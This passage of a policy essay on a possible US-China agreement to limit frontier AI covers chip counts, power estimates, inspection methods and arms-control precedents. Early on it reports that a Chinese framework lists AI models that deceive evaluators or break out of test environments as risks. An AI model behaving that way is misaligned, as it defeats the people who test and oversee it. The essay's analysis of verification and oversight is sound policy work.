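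Official concern is growing, however. A Chinese standards committee has published a safety framework that names self-improving models, models that deceive their evaluators and models that break out of test environments, according to The Indian Express's *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. The framework is guidance and not law. The research group Concordia AI found that only five of China's ten leading developers had reported any safety test results with a release in the past year, The Korea Times reports.

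Many Chinese commentators also suspect the motives behind American proposals. In Global Times' *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua predicts that no American company will really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Inspections would best address Ma's suspicion, because China could see whether American companies had slowed down.

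Scholars at Tsinghua University in Beijing are more open to cooperation but cautious about the military. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), Xiao Qian proposes joint discussions on safety testing and better communication about serious incidents. Sun Chenghao writes that nuclear weapons and other strategic capabilities are too sensitive for much transparency in the near term, and that verification problems and a lack of trust make transparency harder still. He would build on existing principles rather than rush into substantive military talks. He also thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic, and wants China and the United States to agree on red lines instead.

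China's counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes is a network called the China AI Safety and Development Association. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* that its main job was to represent China abroad. Some of its members test models, but the association showed few signs of doing so itself, and its exact relationship with the government was unclear. It could help negotiators agree on what a dangerous model is, but it would need far more power before it could inspect a Chinese company, let alone an army laboratory.

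### Whose promise would bind the army

MIRI's collection contains no statement from the PLA or the Central Military Commission. The premier, vice-premiers, diplomats and professors it quotes have no authority over the army. According to Singer and colleagues, one member of the safety network, a research centre under the industry ministry, does testing for the military industry. That connects the network to military suppliers but not to commanders.

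Xi is the exception because he chairs the commission, but a conference speech isn't an order. Thirteen days after speaking in Shanghai about keeping AI under human control, he told the Politburo that the armed forces should make more use of unmanned intelligent technologies. He could mean both, since an army can build many drones and still keep people in charge of them.

A treaty signed by Xi and ratified by China's legislature would bind China in international law, but the Central Military Commission would still have to issue an order to bind the PLA in practice. That order would have to set out what units could no longer do and give someone the power to check that they complied. American officials would want to see the order, as well as some evidence that did not depend on the commission's word.

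### The size of a forbidden training run

Suppose the two countries agreed not to train any model using as many as 5 × 10²⁶ operations without telling each other. That is five times the threshold in California's law on frontier AI. Suppose also that a developer wanted to finish a secret run of this size in 100 days. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the developer would need

5 × 10²⁶ / (100 × 86,400) ≈ 5.8 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

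An H100 or H200 can in theory do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, but in a large training run it might do only 4 × 10¹⁴ useful ones because it spends much of its time waiting for data. At that rate, the run would need about 145,000 chips. If each used 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site would draw about 200 megawatts, roughly as much as 170,000 American homes.

The same assumptions give very different numbers for other kinds of work:

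| Activity | Chips | Time | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret frontier training run, 5 × 10²⁶ operations | 145,000 | 100 days | about 200 MW |
| Adapting an existing model to military work, 10²⁴ operations | 1,000 | 29 days | 1.4 MW |
| Running an open-weight model in a command post | 16 | as long as needed | about 22 kW |

A cheat could use fewer chips for longer. With a tenth as many, the run would need only 20 megawatts but would take 1,000 days, and the model might be out of date by the time it was finished. Progress in software is a bigger problem. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability each year, after three years a developer could match today's 5 × 10²⁶ model with about 18,000 chips and 25 megawatts. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the limit, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites.

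### How inspectors could look for it

Inspectors would probably begin by counting chips, which is easier than counting most weapons components because few factories can make advanced AI chips. The two countries could record each chip's serial number at the factory and declare where it went. Inspectors could then visit data centres and check a random sample. If 5 per cent of the declared chips had gone missing, checking 60 would give inspectors a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

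That test can't find undeclared chips. China already has an unknown number of smuggled chips, and it also makes its own. If China had two million comparable chips and the American estimate were off by 10 per cent, the 200,000 chips in doubt would be more than enough for the secret run. Counting would become more reliable as newly registered chips replaced old ones, but that would take years. The proposed bargain could help a little, because chips that China bought openly would be much easier to register than smuggled ones.

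The next step would be to find the data centres. A data centre turns almost all of its electricity into heat, which it has to get rid of. Satellites can see cooling equipment, substations and new power lines, and infrared sensors may pick up the heat itself. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* argues that nobody could verify a pacing agreement with China, and one reason it gives is that a frontier AI system doesn't give off gases that a satellite could detect, but satellites could look for these other signs. Power use alone wouldn't identify the site, since a large aluminium smelter uses several times as much. A government could hide the chips inside an industrial complex or divide them among ten smaller sites linked by fast connections. Each of these precautions would take time and money and involve more people who might talk.

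Inspectors would then need to know what a declared data centre was computing. The same 145,000 chips could train a new model or answer customers' questions. Training a large model usually requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, whereas much smaller groups of chips can answer questions. Inspectors could therefore monitor the traffic between chips, or insist on connections too slow for a large training run to be practical. They could also ask the developer to keep sealed records of a training run, then repeat a short, randomly chosen stretch of it on a computer that both sides trust and check that the result matches the records.

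These methods are immature. Models now learn partly by attempting huge numbers of tasks, which can look to a monitor much like serving customers. Engineers could build the monitoring into the chip, but each government would fear that the other had hidden something else in it. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged "backdoors" in its H20 chips, which Nvidia denied existed.

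Inspectors who could visit at short notice, question staff and follow up on odd results would catch much that remote monitoring misses. Chinese regulators can already inspect models, but Poe Zhao, a technology analyst interviewed by The Indian Express, points out that China's rules do not give independent evaluators a continuing role inside laboratories. Beijing would have to create such a role for foreigners or an international body, and it would surely try to exempt the army.

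Whistleblowers could reveal sites that inspectors had never heard of. A secret run on this scale would need engineers, electricians and suppliers, and any one of them could expose it. But a Chinese whistleblower would face enormous risk, and few would come forward without a safe way to leave the country. American employees would be safer but could still face prosecution for revealing classified work.

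Finally, intelligence agencies could intercept messages, recruit spies and compare their findings with the official declarations. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with satellites the other side was using to check compliance with their arms treaties, and not to deliberately hide weapons from those satellites. An AI agreement could include the same promise for data centres. But an agency that learned of a hidden site from a spy might keep quiet to protect him, so intelligence would be most useful for deciding where to send inspectors.

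No single method would be enough, but several together would reinforce each other. Anyone cheating might keep 145,000 chips off the register, but would also have to disguise the power supply and keep hundreds of people silent for months. A ban on very large training runs therefore looks checkable, provided inspectors get access and uncertainty about China's existing chips falls substantially.

### Why military use is harder to check

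The sixteen chips in the command post would fit in two servers, and a generator on a truck could power them. The PLA could equip 1,000 command posts with 16,000 chips, about a ninth of what the secret training run needs. A command post with these servers would look like any other in satellite images. Even an inspector on site would have to read the servers' contents to know whether the model was used to schedule fuel deliveries or choose targets, and no army would allow that.

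Software can also change between inspections. An officer could show inspectors a version that waits for human approval, then install a different one after they leave. This is a serious problem for any rule on human control, including the promise about nuclear weapons. Even years of inspecting a missile launcher might not reveal whether a person or software had recommended a launch.

Adapting a model for the army falls in between. A thousand chips would fit in an ordinary commercial data centre, where their 1.4 megawatts of power use would not stand out. A limit that covered only very large runs would not stop the PLA from adapting published models, though the PLA would have to wait longer for better ones.

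An agreement might also cover things other than computing. The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable* suggests that common test methods could help the two countries set a threshold for offensive cyber capabilities. Inspectors could apply such a test to commercial models before release, but not to models they didn't know existed.

### Two arms control precedents

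The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing or possessing biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. A country that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that appeared to make civilian medicines and vaccines.

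In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat. Western governments suspected a biological weapons programme but learned its scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. It had employed tens of thousands of people and stayed largely hidden for well over a decade, and a defector revealed more about it than satellites did.

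By contrast, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, known as the INF Treaty, required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side declared its missiles and bases, and inspectors checked the declarations, watched the destruction and could return at short notice. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, and Soviet inspectors beside one in Magna, Utah. By 1991, the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles.

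A very large training run is somewhat like the missiles, because it needs specialised equipment that comes from a few factories and sits in large buildings. Inspectors could watch the gates of a chip factory much as they did at Votkinsk. Military software is more like the biological weapons, because small teams can work on it in buildings with an innocent purpose, using equipment that has both civilian and military uses.

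The comparison with missiles still understates how hard an AI limit would be to check. The INF Treaty banned a whole class of weapon, so a single missile was proof of a violation. Nobody would ban AI chips, so inspectors would have to distinguish permitted from forbidden uses of the same chips. The INF inspections also ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden missile, and it withdrew in 2019, partly because China had never been bound by the treaty and had built many such missiles. An AI agreement would need inspections that lasted as long as the limit, and a way to include any other country that caught up.

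### What the United States would have to open

China would not accept inspectors unless the United States did too. Chinese officials would want to see the data centres of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, where most of the largest American training runs take place. They would also ask about Pentagon and intelligence agency computers, and about commercial data centres that do classified work. If Washington refused to discuss those, Beijing could do the same for the PLA's computers.

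An inspector close enough to check a company's training run might learn how it worked or help someone steal the model. Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly hold back some access even from evaluators they chose themselves, and they would worry far more about giving it to Chinese engineers. Companies would more readily accept inspectors from neutral countries, or sealed instruments that reported only whether a run had stayed under the limit.

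The United States has resisted such openness before. In 1998 Congress passed a law to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention that let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. In 2001 the United States rejected a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, arguing that they would endanger defence and commercial secrets and still not catch cheats. An administration that opposes "globalist regulation" would probably make the same argument about AI.

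A compromise might let each country keep some military sites closed, as long as they held no more than 10,000 chips in total. At the speeds assumed above, those chips would take almost four years to complete a secret run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The cap would leave room for command posts, intelligence analysis and a good deal of military research, and neither army would have to show the other what it was doing. But the Pentagon would have to reveal roughly how much AI hardware it has, and both governments would have to trust a count of all the chips outside the closed sites. No such count yet exists for China's smuggled and domestically made chips.
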